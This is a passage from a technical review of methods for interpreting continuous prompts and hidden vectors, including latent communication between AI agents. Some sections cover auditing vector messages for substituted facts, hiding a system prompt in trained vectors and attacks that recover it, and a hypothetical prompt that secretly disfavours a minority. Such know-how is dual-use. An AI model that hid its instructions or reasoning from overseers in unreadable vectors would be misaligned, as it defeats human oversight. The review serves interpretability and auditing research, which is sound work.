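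Ramati and colleagues trained prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. A prompt for film reviews produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", and one for news produced "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" The best descriptions contained every answer label. Descriptions improved as the prompts became longer and more accurate. TREC was an exception, with low accuracy and poor descriptions, and they left it out of their main results.

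A description can name the right task and still miss what a particular prompt does. Ramati and colleagues studied this with SNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which certain words happen to go with certain labels. A trained prompt may rely on such a word, for example by making the model choose "entailment" too often when "outside" appears. They asked the model which features the task used and counted how often such words appeared in the answers. The model's predictions were more biased towards the matching label when the words appeared than when they didn't (*p* ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹). This is better evidence than a plausible description because it concerns the model's errors. Still, both the words and the bias could increase during training without one explaining the other.

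Ramati and colleagues did not test their descriptions as substitutes for the prompts. They write that the descriptions are not replacements for the prompts and don't necessarily make the model produce the right labels. They suggest a stricter test for the future, in which researchers would edit a description, turn it back into a continuous prompt and see whether the model's performance changes accordingly.

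### Descriptions used as prompts

Kongsomjit and colleagues ran a substitution test on both InSPEcT and a method of their own. They found that InSPEcT depends heavily on which two layers the investigator chooses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 possible pairs, and most produced nonsense. They used the pair whose descriptions best matched the true ones on a sample of tasks, which is possible only for tasks one already knows. On a collection of 5,500 small classification tasks, even that pair recovered none of the answer labels.

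Their alternative is a translator, a copy of the same Llama model trained further on pairs of continuous prompts and task descriptions. One version learned to list the answer labels of classification tasks, and on new tasks it named 80% of them. For a prompt that sorted sentences into drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, it wrote "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo". The translator is very unlikely to have produced all five instruments without information from the vectors. But it also listed three that weren't in the task, and someone who saw only the output couldn't tell which three were wrong.

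Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a second version of the translator on the written instructions for 539 varied tasks. They tested it on 96 other tasks by giving its descriptions to the unmodified model as ordinary text prompts. They scored the overlap between the model's outputs and the correct ones from 0 to 1. The continuous prompts averaged about 0.70. The translator's descriptions averaged 0.22, or 32% of the continuous prompts' score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions.

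The 32% doesn't subtract what the model achieves with an uninformative prompt. A generic instruction to predict the output did no better than InSPEcT's descriptions, so it scored at most about 0.09. With that baseline subtracted, the retained share of the gain is between 21% and 31%. Kongsomjit and colleagues also generated ten descriptions per task and used the one that worked best on training examples. Without this selection, the score was 0.18.

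However, the original instructions written by people scored only 0.236 on the training tasks, so the translator's descriptions were nearly as useful to the model as true ones. A quarter of them matched or beat the true description. Most of the continuous prompt's advantage seems to lie in details that neither text contains. A continuous prompt can convey the exact format of an answer and many small regularities in the data that a short instruction leaves out.

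The translator also makes serious mistakes. For the SST-5 film ratings, it produced instructions to label a sentence as "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO". The text is fluent and specific, and nothing in it indicates an error. InSPEcT's failures are often gibberish, which makes them easier to spot.

Ramati and colleagues had found that better prompts gave better descriptions, but the translator recovered all five labels from one prompt that was only 41% accurate. A description can apparently reveal a prompt's task even when the prompt performs it badly. Kongsomjit and colleagues note a related limit, which is that their training data describe what a task is, not how a prompt solves it. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a prompt that ranks job applicants and secretly disfavours a minority. A translator trained on task descriptions would probably report, at best, that the prompt ranks applicants.

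### Multiple-choice questions about hidden vectors

The Calibrated Latent Reader (CLR) is a small transformer that receives a set of vectors, a question and a list of possible answers. It assigns each answer a probability rather than describing the vectors in full. Wang and colleagues, who developed CLR, tested it on CODI, a method that trains a model to reason in continuous vectors instead of text. The GPT-2 version of CODI uses six such vectors to solve a grade-school maths problem. CLR had to pick the model's final answer from four options without seeing the problem.

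| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Patchscope with no training | 24.5% |
| Trained reader with the vectors blanked out | 35.9% |
| Attention probe (a small classifier trained for this question) | 65.4% |
| CLR | 76.1% |
| LatentQA with a 1.7-billion-weight model | 76.8% |

The untrained Patchscope did no better than guessing, which shows that inserting vectors into a model doesn't guarantee a meaningful answer. This doesn't contradict the results for InSPEcT, whose source models were much larger and trained to follow instructions, while here a GPT-2 model was used to interpret its own vectors. The two best readers were both trained on vectors with known answers, and CLR needed several hundred times less computation than LatentQA.

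A general objection to using a model as a reader is that it may supply its own knowledge. The row with blanked vectors tests this. A reader with no information from the vectors still scored almost 11 points above chance, because some options look more like final answers than others. CLR scored 40 points higher, so most of its advantage over chance comes from the vectors. The translator's harp, cello and banjo show the same problem in free text, where it is harder to measure.

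Wang and colleagues also used CLR to check messages between two copies of Qwen3-4B. The sender receives private facts, passes on a key-value cache, and makes a public statement about those facts. An auditor works out which answers the statement implies to 16 factual questions, then uses CLR to check whether the cache supports them. If the average log-probability of the expected answers is too low, the auditor raises an alarm. To set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, Wang and colleagues scored clean messages and chose a value that about 5% of them fell below. This rate should hold for new messages if they resemble the clean ones.

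In 2,000 synthetic test cases, the auditor detected 93.1% of the messages in which someone had substituted a different fact, with false alarms on 5.07% of clean messages. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it detected 83.9%. A reader that saw only the questions detected 4.3% at the first threshold, about what false alarms alone would give. The attention probe detected 97.9%, more than CLR, although it answered only 71.0% of the factual questions correctly. CLR was the most accurate reader, answering 99.5% correctly.

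These results depend on the auditor knowing what to ask. The auditor can use CLR to check whether a message agrees with a statement about a listed fact, but not to discover that the message contains something else. CLR also works from a compressed version of the cache, so it can't detect any difference that the compression removes.

Reading a fact correctly doesn't establish that the receiving model uses it either. Wang and colleagues note that, in general, a trained reader can find information in hidden vectors that the model's own computation doesn't use. In their experiment, changing one private fact did move the receiver's probability of the corresponding answer by 13.8 percentage points, a modest effect for content that CLR could read almost perfectly. Accuracy in reading a message is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the message affects the receiver.

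## Whether readings mislead when nobody intends it

Khashabi and colleagues trained their prompts towards unrelated text, so their result doesn't show how often a reading misleads when nobody has tried to disguise the prompt. Nobody appears to have measured this in a large sample of working prompts. Smaller studies of prompts trained without a target text suggest that the nearest tokens are usually uninformative. Vectors that a model computes itself are often much easier to read.

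An ordinary prompt can accidentally end up with a reading that is a sensible sentence about the wrong subject if its training starts from sensible words. Such a reading is more dangerous than a string of unrelated word fragments. The fragments are useless, but few people would mistake them for an explanation.

### Copying a system prompt into vectors

Companies often customise a chatbot with hidden written instructions, called a system prompt, and users often extract them. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues replaced the written instructions with trained vectors that had the same effect, using the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Most of their system prompts set a style, such as replying with a pirate accent, and some also named a task.

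Pape and colleagues started training from the embeddings of ten random tokens. They then adjusted the vectors to reduce the difference between the model's output under the vectors and its output under the written prompt, using 640 user inputs. They wanted to hide the original prompt, but the loss has no term for the nearest tokens, so they did not train the vectors to read as anything in particular.

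The vectors preserved the behaviour. The researchers compared outputs using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests truthfulness, outputs under the vectors scored 40.3 against outputs under the written prompt. With no system prompt, the score was 18.1. Two batches of outputs from the written prompt scored only 37.1 against each other, because the model samples its words at random. Pape and colleagues suggest that the vectors make the model more consistent, though choosing the best score from each training run may also have raised the result.

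They then projected the vectors to their nearest tokens and compared the resulting text with the original prompt, averaging over all styles and datasets:

| Similarity to the original prompt | Random tokens | Nearest tokens, Euclidean | Nearest tokens, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits (Levenshtein) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Longest common subsequence | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
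| Meaning (cosine between text embeddings) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The nearest tokens were no closer in meaning to the original prompt than random text was, but they did slightly better on the three measures of spelling and wording. A manual check suggests this is because the vast majority of the tokens were still the random ones from which training had started, but a few had changed, and some of these resembled words in the original, such as "summary". Someone who knew the starting tokens could have looked only at the changes, but anyone else would have found it hard to tell the useful words from the accidental ones.

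Another attack recovered more by starting from the nearest tokens and swapping them to find a fluent text prompt that made the model behave as it did under the vectors. The search produced phrases such as "pirate accent" and "southern accent" among much nonsense, and raised the similarity in meaning to 0.34. Because the search compared outputs, it recovered these phrases from the vectors' effect on the model rather than their position in embedding space.

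Pape and colleagues don't report a round-trip test, but a prompt made mostly of random tokens is unlikely to produce a pirate accent. With the settings they give, their algorithm makes only about 30 updates, which might be why so few nearest tokens changed.

### Readings that preserve the starting tokens

Short training can't be the whole explanation, because vectors can move a long way and keep the same nearest token. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, most prompt vectors were still closer to their starting token than to any other, even in models where they had turned more than 70 degrees away from it.

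Geometry makes this less strange than it sounds. Write the trained vector as *v* = *e* + *δ*, where *e* is the embedding of the starting token and *δ* is the change, and suppose that *δ* is perpendicular to every token embedding. Training then has a simple effect on each measure of closeness:

- The dot product of *v* with each token is the same as that of *e*.
- The cosine similarity to every token shrinks by the same factor, ‖*e*‖ / ‖*v*‖.
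- The squared Euclidean distance to every token grows by the same amount, ‖*δ*‖².

The ranking of the tokens stays the same under all three measures, however long *δ* is. Even when *δ* is nearly four times as long as *e*, which lowers the cosine similarity to the starting token to 0.25, the reading doesn't change. Real changes can't be perpendicular to every token when the embeddings span the whole space. But in thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given token, so a change has to point quite specifically towards another token to alter the reading.

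The change can still affect the model greatly. In the distillation experiments, a random starting prompt scored 2% on one measure of effect and 78% after 40 updates. Because nearly all the nearest tokens stayed the same, a round trip through them would almost restore the starting prompt and should remove most of what training had added. Three written instructions with the same intent as the trained prompt also failed to reproduce its effect.

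Other experiments show the same influence of the starting point. *WARP* (2021) trained prompts for a model that fills in hidden words, and started most of them from the mask token, which marks a hidden word. The prompt for CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, stayed close to that start. For SST-2, which uses film reviews, the closest tokens include "forums", "bio" and "mang", which have no obvious connection to the reviews. The prompt for MRPC, a paraphrase task, started from a model already trained on MNLI, a natural language inference task, and the readings for both tasks contain "informing" and "entit". The shared start could explain this overlap just as well as a shared purpose, which a person comparing the two readings might infer.

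*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trained the embedding of a new token that started as a copy of "thing". After training, "thing" was still the nearest token, although in the Qwen and Gemma models the vector had moved far from it. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the vector stayed closer, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. Before any further training of OLMo, "thing" and the new token made reckless answers more likely by similar amounts, but so did every other one-word prompt in the test, so the match is little evidence that "thing" is an accurate reading of the vector.

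Starting points only partly explain the readings. Lester and colleagues found answer labels near prompts that started from random numbers, and some of the changed tokens in the obfuscation study were relevant. *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that the learning rate also matters, and that trained vectors sometimes end up far from the region of the token embeddings. Two researchers training prompts for the same task could therefore get quite different readings because they chose different settings.

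A nearest-token reading is most likely to mislead by accident when training starts from a sensible instruction. Suppose a developer starts a prompt from the words "Decide whether this review is positive", then trains it on data in which the labels mostly depend on the length of the review. The nearest tokens may well still spell the instruction, which would look more plausible than most readings, even though the trained vectors make the model judge length.

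Behavioural tests also provide evidence against interpreting ordinary trained prompts by their nearest tokens. Ju and colleagues replaced such prompts with their nearest tokens and lost the entire accuracy gain on three of four datasets. Patel and colleagues write that the substitution loses all of a prompt's gain, but they give no figures. These results come from small, older models and short classification prompts, but they are still the most direct evidence on prompts that nobody has disguised, and they suggest that unfaithful readings are common.

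### Hidden steps in arithmetic

Coconut, like CODI, trains a model to reason in vectors. It uses the final-layer vector at one position as the input at the next, in place of a token embedding. CODI does the same but first passes the vector through a small trained network. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, applied both methods to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six reasoning vectors per problem.

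One of their problems asks how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference solution, called the gold trace, is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. In an unembedding readout of the Coconut model's vectors, 30, 40 and 70 are the top tokens at three different positions, so a reader would see the intermediate results in the right order. Other positions give end markers and separators, and the readouts rarely contain the operations, so the reader would have to work out how the numbers are related.

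To check this on more than a thousand problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position and searched them for the gold trace. The search works backwards from the answer and requires the numbers that go into each step to appear before its result. They also accepted alternative correct solutions. The search found a complete trace in the following shares of the problems that each model had solved:

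| Model | Numbers must come from the vectors | Numbers may also come from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 65% | 93% |
| The other three models | 8–17% | 65–71% |

Traces from unrelated problems of the same length were much rarer. Even when the search could choose the best of five, it found one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the ten-token lists do not contain just any solution one looks for. The higher column needs some caution because it allows the numbers to come from the question. A one-step problem that the model answers correctly then passes automatically, since nothing is left to find in the vectors. In three of the four models, the vectors seem to hold results but usually not the numbers that produced them. On problems that the models got wrong, the search still found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases when numbers could come from the question, so finding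 a trace does not prove that the model followed it.

A further test did not need the gold trace. The program proposed calculations that could have produced the top number at each position, then changed a number in the question and checked whether the readout changed to match. For example, if the crossword problem had four crosswords instead of three, the 30 should become 40. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, 93% of the correct solutions had a complete trace in which every step passed at least one of three such checks, and 67% had one in which every step passed all three. This shows that the numbers in the readout depend on those in the question, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the model uses them to reach its answer.

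Dilgren and Wiegreffe also note that both methods train on written solutions, which may be why the vectors are readable. A model that learned to reason in vectors without such examples might not represent its steps as tokens. On two datasets of logic puzzles, the models gave almost the same answers with the reasoning vectors removed. Interpreting vectors that a model doesn't need could produce a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how the model reaches its answers. They therefore limited the search for traces to arithmetic, where the vectors did make a difference.

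Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied similar models with up to 8 billion weights. They averaged the vectors that corresponded to each written step and put the result through the output matrix. The top token matched with an accuracy of 0.38, which is better than chance but far too low for a transcript. They call the vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning. That seems too strong, because in their own experiments removing all the reasoning vectors changed only 10.7% of the answers, and transplanting vectors from another problem changed 2.5%.

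### Computation behind a row of dots

A vector's nearest-token reading can be accurate but useless. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked large models questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, without letting them write out any reasoning. The researchers inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. With filler, the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% on systems of equations and from 54% to 72% on questions that combine one fact with an addition.

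Each dot's input vector is exactly the embedding of a dot, so the nearest-token reading is correct under Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, and converting the vector to a token and back leaves it unchanged. But the reading gives no information about the sum, because the model computes the sum in later layers, where information from the question reaches the positions of the dots.

Brauer and colleagues read those later vectors as follows:

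1. They applied the unembedding readout at every dot in the second half of the model's layers.
2. They subtracted each token's average probability across examples, which removed tokens that were always likely.
3. They added up the remaining scores for each token and kept the 50 highest.
4. They gave this list to another language model without showing it the question, and asked what numbers or concepts the first model had been reasoning about.

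Across four kinds of task, the intermediate values appeared among the top two tokens of the relevant type in 35% to 85% of the correctly answered examples. With the second model's help, the figure rose to between 82% and 94%, compared with about 1% with shuffled token lists. The second model used context, such as the names of elements, to pick out the relevant numbers. Removing everything except numbers from the lists for the hardest task reduced its success on DeepSeek V3 from 82.3% to 36.4%. This method involves much more than looking up one token per vector, but the information still came from a readout through the vocabulary.

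The experiment also tested whether the vectors at the dots affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the cached keys and values at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. Among the possible next tokens, the typical rank of the first question's answer rose from 96 to 11, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The contents of those positions therefore affect the answer, though the model also draws on the rest of its input.

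The tasks all have easily named intermediate values, and nobody had trained the models to hide them. A plan or intention may not correspond to any short list of tokens, and the readout misses whatever the model represents in directions that the output matrix ignores. Brauer and colleagues make no claim about those cases.

### Words for parts of a picture

Whether nearest-token readings of image features mislead depends heavily on the model and on what an investigator compares the vectors with. Nobody trains the vectors for image patches to have misleading neighbours, and one might even expect them to land near words for what the patch shows.

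Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, found that the tokens nearest to GPT-J's image vectors matched the image no better than tokens near random vectors did. The image encoder, BEIT, was trained on pictures without any text, and a single linear layer converted its output into 196 input vectors for GPT-J. For 1,000 photographs, the researchers looked up the five tokens nearest to each vector and used CLIPScore to measure how well they matched the picture. These tokens averaged 19.17, compared with 19.22 for the neighbours of random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from people's descriptions of the photographs. GPT-J still wrote reasonable captions from the same vectors, so they must have contained information about the pictures.

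The translation into words seems to happen inside the model. Schwettmann and colleagues identified units, mostly between layers 5 and 10 of GPT-J's 28, that respond to particular visual content and make related words more likely. The words from these units scored 23.43, almost as high as the model's own captions at 23.62. Switching off the most influential units reduced the probability of the relevant caption word by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random units had little effect. GPT-J's odd central tokens may also have contributed to the poor result at the input, since they tend to be the nearest neighbours of many unrelated vectors.

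Later work found more meaning near the input. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared three readings of image vectors in 15 models. One takes the nearest token embeddings by cosine similarity, and another is the unembedding readout. The third, LatentLens, compares the vector with those that the same language model computes for words in real sentences:

1. Run the language model on about three million picture captions and save its vectors for the words at several layers.
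2. Find the saved vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.
3. Return the words they came from, together with their sentences.

A match might be the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", which is more specific than any single token. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the top five words was related to the picture. Averaged over all models and layers, it accepted 32% of the nearest-token readings, 24% of the unembedding readouts and 68% of the LatentLens readings. Its judgements agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples. The criterion is lenient because one related word is enough, and that word may refer to something elsewhere in the picture. Some of the 32% may therefore be matches by chance, which the comparison with random vectors in GPT-J was better designed to detect.

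Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the language model. Krojer and colleagues trained nine combinations of three language models and three image encoders in the same way. Nearest tokens were interpretable for 34% to 62% of the vectors in the OLMo models, 20% to 50% in the Llama 3 models, and fewer than 20% in the Qwen2 models. One of the encoders, DINOv2, had learned without text, as BEIT had, but its vectors were still interpretable. An encoder's lack of language training therefore can't by itself explain the failure in GPT-J.

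High similarity doesn't guarantee a useful word, even with LatentLens. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) repeated the method on newer models and found that a small share of the closest matches were blank spaces, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper's own method, the verbalization lens, matched or outperformed LatentLens. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the content they found affects the model's behaviour, so their results show that words can describe the image vectors but don't establish that the model treats the vectors as those words.

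### What separates the readable vectors

How a vector was made seems to matter most. When training adjusts a vector's numbers directly, many different positions can do the same job, and nothing requires the final position to reflect the vector's content. In an extreme case, researchers compressed up to 1,568 tokens of text into one trained vector from which the model could reconstruct the text. One nearest token could hardly summarise that much text. *CoRoVA* (2025) later found that the same text could end up in widely separated vectors, and that a small change to a vector often produced completely different text, so even a vector's general location was a poor guide to its content. In the same study, a network trained to produce such vectors from text only memorised a small set.

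Vectors that a model computes have less freedom because the same weights produce all of them, so similar inputs tend to give similar vectors. A language model's final layer is also trained to produce vectors that the output matrix can turn into the right next token. The vectors in Coconut come from that layer and replace written steps, so it makes sense that reading them with that matrix gives numbers. Image vectors also come from a shared component, but it was trained to help the model write captions, not to predict a token at each patch, which may be why their readings vary so much more.

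How well a readout works also depends on the layer. In the models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the unembedding readout gave interpretable results for fewer than 25% of image vectors in the early layers, but for 60% to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. Even at the input, image vectors often resembled text vectors from layers 8 to 16 more than they resembled token embeddings, so the embedding table is the wrong stage of processing to compare them with. The output matrix is also biased towards what comes next. On a picture containing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" while the unembedding readout returned "potato". Krojer and colleagues suggest trying LatentLens on continuous prompts, where comparison with later layers might reveal more than the embedding table does.

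Keeping vectors close to tokens helps if the model then has to use those tokens. Pape and colleagues also trained a version of their system prompts that could contain only real tokens, starting the same way and again aiming to match the original outputs. The pirate prompt came out mostly garbage but included "Speak pirate tone", and the robot-style prompt included "Use robotic behavior". Output similarity on TruthfulQA fell from 40.3 to 33.0. The search could improve the prompt only by changing its tokens, so the random start did not prevent a relevant reading.

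Chang and colleagues make a related argument about models with tied matrices, which use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. In these models, choosing the top token and looking up its embedding replaces the final vector with the embedding of a nearby token. If the vector is already close to that embedding, feeding it back directly closely approximates writing the token. On their measure of how well latent reasoning works, models with tied matrices scored 2.97 and models with separate matrices scored 1.15. This fits the argument, but they measured accuracy and did not compare how readable the vectors were.

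A nearest-token reading can mislead even when the vector is close to the token. In the distillation experiments, the GPT-OSS prompts barely changed direction from their starting tokens but still changed how the model reasoned. An investigator can measure the distance to the nearest token and choose the layer at which to read a vector, but usually has to rely on whoever supplied the vector to learn how it was made.

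## What a nearest-token reading shows about a message between agents

An auditor of a multi-agent system usually knows more about its vectors than someone who finds a trained prompt knows about that prompt, because the communication protocol specifies how the sender computes the vectors. This helps the auditor judge how useful a nearest-token reading is for each kind of message.

### Averaged embeddings

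CIPHER's vectors, which average the token embeddings using the sender's own probabilities as weights, ought to be the easiest to read. Pham and colleagues motivate them with a model that writes "9" where the right digit is "6". Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with "9" at (1, 0), "6" at (0, 1) and "8" at (0.6, 0.6). A sender that gives 55% to "9" and 45% to "6" produces this vector:

0.55 × (1, 0) + 0.45 × (0, 1) = (0.55, 0.45)

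It reads as "8", a digit to which the sender gave no probability at all. Changing the measure of closeness doesn't help:

| Measure | "9" | "6" | "8" | Weights on "9" for which a mix of "9" and "6" reads as "8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (smaller is closer) | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 26% to 74% |
| Cosine similarity (larger is closer) | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.995 | 29% to 71% |
| Dot product (larger is closer) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 40% to 60% |

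If "8" is not in the vocabulary, the same vector reads as "9". A mix of 95% and 5% also reads as "9", although its sender was almost certain and the first sender was almost undecided. The receiver can respond differently because it gets (0.55, 0.45) from the first sender and (0.95, 0.05) from the second, but a person who sees only the text can't tell the two messages apart.

A wrong third token like "8" is unlikely to turn up by chance in a real model. Suppose all embeddings have the same length, "9" and "6" have cosine similarity *c*, and a third token has similarity *a* with both. A mix with weight *p* on "9", the heavier token, reads as the third token only if

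*a* > *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*

When *p* is 0.55 and *c* is 0, *a* has to exceed 0.55. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.014, and even the closest of 248,320 random tokens would reach only about 0.07. Real digits are much more similar to one another than that, but if all three are equally similar, *a* equals *c* and the condition can never hold. The third token has to be more similar to each of the other two than they are to each other. A third word this similar would often be close in meaning to the two it replaces, but a third digit would be the wrong number.

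Tokens near the centre of the embedding table, like the odd strings in GPT-J, are a more serious exception. Measure positions from the average of all token embeddings, and suppose that the ordinary tokens lie at distance 1 from it in perpendicular directions. If the largest weight in a message vector is *p*, then

(distance to the top token)² − (distance to the centre)² = 1 − 2*p*

The centre is closer whenever *p* is below one half. In a table like GPT-J's, Euclidean distance would therefore match every vector whose top token has less than half the probability to one of those strings. Pham and colleagues' legible transcripts suggest that this was uncommon for LLaMA2-70B, at least at the temperatures they used there.

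The loss of the sender's uncertainty is different because it happens whatever the number of dimensions. The projection returns one token for a whole region of mixes, and one token from a vocabulary of 248,320 can convey at most about 18 bits. Little is lost when the sender is confident, but CIPHER's advantage over text is largest when the sender is uncertain. The reading therefore omits the most information at the positions where sending vectors instead of text helps most.

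That gain may not exist for every model. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran CIPHER as a baseline, with three copies of the small model Llama-3.2-1B debating over two rounds. CIPHER's accuracy averaged 49.8% over eight sets of questions, compared with 49.5% for debate in text. Either the extra information was of no use or the model was too small to use it, so turning those messages into text would probably have reduced accuracy only slightly.

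### Hidden states and adapters

Many systems that send hidden states pass them through an adapter, a small trained network between the sender and the receiver. An investigator can try to read the vectors as words before or after the adapter. Before it, the unembedding readout suits a final-layer hidden state better than nearest-token projection does, because the sender's output matrix links that state to the vocabulary. After it, the vectors are in the form the receiver takes as input, so comparing them with the receiver's embedding table at least makes geometric sense. But adapters are normally trained to improve the receiver's performance, and that objective doesn't push their outputs toward token embeddings.

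*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Interlat. One model writes a plan, and its final-layer hidden states at each position of the plan pass through an adapter to a second model, which acts in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver, the system completed 70.5% of tasks of a familiar kind. Without the adapter it completed 4.1%, although the receiver's responses were still fluent. The receiver evidently can't use raw hidden states as if they were token embeddings, which is a good reason not to interpret them by their nearest tokens.

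The readout has a better claim here. Each hidden state is the one from which the sender predicted the next token of its plan, so a readout would largely reproduce the plan. Du and colleagues also tested what happens when the receiver gets the written plan in place of the vectors:

| Receiver | Tasks | Hidden states | Written plan | No message | Share of the gain kept by the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
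| Qwen2.5-7B | familiar | 70.5% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | new | 65.4% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | familiar | 61.2% | 54.5% | 50.5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | new | 57.5% | 47.3% | 44.0% | 24% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | familiar | 70.7% | 62.9% | 63.6% | −10% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | new | 70.9% | 60.8% | 58.4% | 19% |

Even the text the vectors came from provided at most 38% of their benefit. This comparison is somewhat unfair to text, because the receiver was trained mainly to use vectors and was rewarded for responding differently to the right message than to one from another task. A single model fine-tuned on written plans reached 67.1% on the familiar tasks, so written plans can help more than the 64.3% suggests.

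To show that the messages carry meaning, Du and colleagues damaged them in various ways. Qwen2.5-7B's success on familiar tasks fell to 61.4% with a message from another task and to 57.9% with the vectors randomly rotated, which is worse than with no message. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones scored 65.7%, more than the written plan did. On new tasks they scored 64.9%, almost as much as the real message. LLaMA3.1-8B lost much more from the same replacement, so the result depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B may benefit from any vectors of roughly the right kind, or the mean of a message may itself contain information about the task. Reading the message word by word would be of little use in either case.

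Du and colleagues then trained a model to compress the messages from about 440 vectors down to eight. The receiver still completed 66.4% of the familiar tasks. A nearest-token reading of such a message has eight tokens, while the plan has hundreds, so the reading could hardly convey the plan even if every token were relevant.

Mou and colleagues' own system, HyLaT, sends six vectors that stand for an agent's reasoning, followed by a short answer in ordinary text. In the main version, all the agents share one model and there is no adapter, so the vectors enter the receiver exactly where token embeddings would. Their nearest tokens are easy to compute, but training gives no reason to expect those tokens to be informative. Training compares two runs of the model, one with a written explanation and one with the six vectors, and makes their internal activations match at the position just before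 the answer. The vectors are therefore roughly equivalent, at that position during training, to the whole explanation, which their nearest tokens can't reproduce.

Mou and colleagues offer two observations as evidence that the vectors are meaningful. Vectors from different datasets form separate clusters, and in the second round of a debate, an agent producing its own vectors attends mostly to the other agent's. The clusters are weak evidence because the datasets differ in subject and format, so vectors that encoded only the topic would also form clusters. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that attention patterns are not causal explanations and that decoding the vectors is "still highly challenging". A person following a HyLaT debate can read each agent's answer but not the reasons the agent passed on with it.

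Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe LatentMAS, which needs no trained adapter. Each agent reasons by feeding its final hidden state *h* back in as the next input, for up to 80 steps. To make *h* resemble an input, the system multiplies it by a fixed matrix *A* = *W*⁺*E*, where *E* is the embedding table, *W* the output matrix and *W*⁺ its pseudo-inverse. This is the matrix that comes closest, in the least-squares sense, to turning every token's output vector *u*ᵢ into its embedding *e*ᵢ. If *W* has full column rank, multiplying out the formula gives

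*hA* = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = *h*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹*u*ᵢ

Each step is therefore a weighted sum of token embeddings, as in CIPHER, but the weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1. The vector may lie well outside the region the token embeddings occupy, and its nearest token may not be the one with the largest weight. In a model that ties its two matrices, such as Qwen3-4B, the formula makes *A* the identity, so *h* goes back in unchanged. A nearest-token reading by dot product then gives the token that the model would have ranked first as output.

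Zou and colleagues argue that these vectors can hold far more than tokens. On their assumption about how models represent concepts, reasoning in vectors can be about 236 times as efficient as text for Qwen3-4B and 471 times for Qwen3-14B. If receivers used all that capacity, the nearest token to each vector would capture very little of the message. But the estimate covers only what a vector could express, and only experiments can show how much of that a receiver uses.

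### Why a cache has no nearest token

LatentMAS sends the sender's key-value cache rather than those vectors themselves. The cache covers the sender's prompt and its reasoning steps, and the receiver puts it in front of its own cache, layer by layer. In each layer, attention multiplies the hidden state at a position by one matrix to get a key and by another to get a value. The key is used to compute how much weight later positions give to the value.

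Deep in the network, a token's key depends on the text before it. The word "bank" has a different key after "river" than after "savings" because the hidden state contains information from the preceding text. Liu warns that in many models a key also encodes its position in the sequence, so the same word has different keys at different positions. The projection needs a fixed list of candidates to compare with, and since no table lists one key per token for such a layer, the investigator has to construct one.

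The first layer is an exception because its keys depend only on the input vector and its position. An investigator could compute the key that every token would have at that position and pick the token whose key is closest. That would give an approximate reading of what entered the model at that step, but not of anything the later layers computed from it.

For deeper layers, one could collect keys from a large set of sentences and return the words whose keys are closest to those in the message, or train a network to turn cache entries back into hidden states and apply the readout to those. The second approach may have no unique answer, because keys often contain fewer numbers than the hidden state they come from, so many hidden states produce the same keys. One can also skip translation and query a trained reader about particular facts, as Wang and colleagues do with their Calibrated Latent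 Reader. The reading depends on the method as well as the message, so two careful investigators could get different readings of the same cache.

Much of a LatentMAS message comes from the sender's prompt, which consisted of ordinary tokens, so no projection is needed to identify the tokens at those positions. But the cache there also contains what the sender computed while reading the prompt, just as the positions of meaningless dots can hold the intermediate results of a sum.

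### Replacing one message with another

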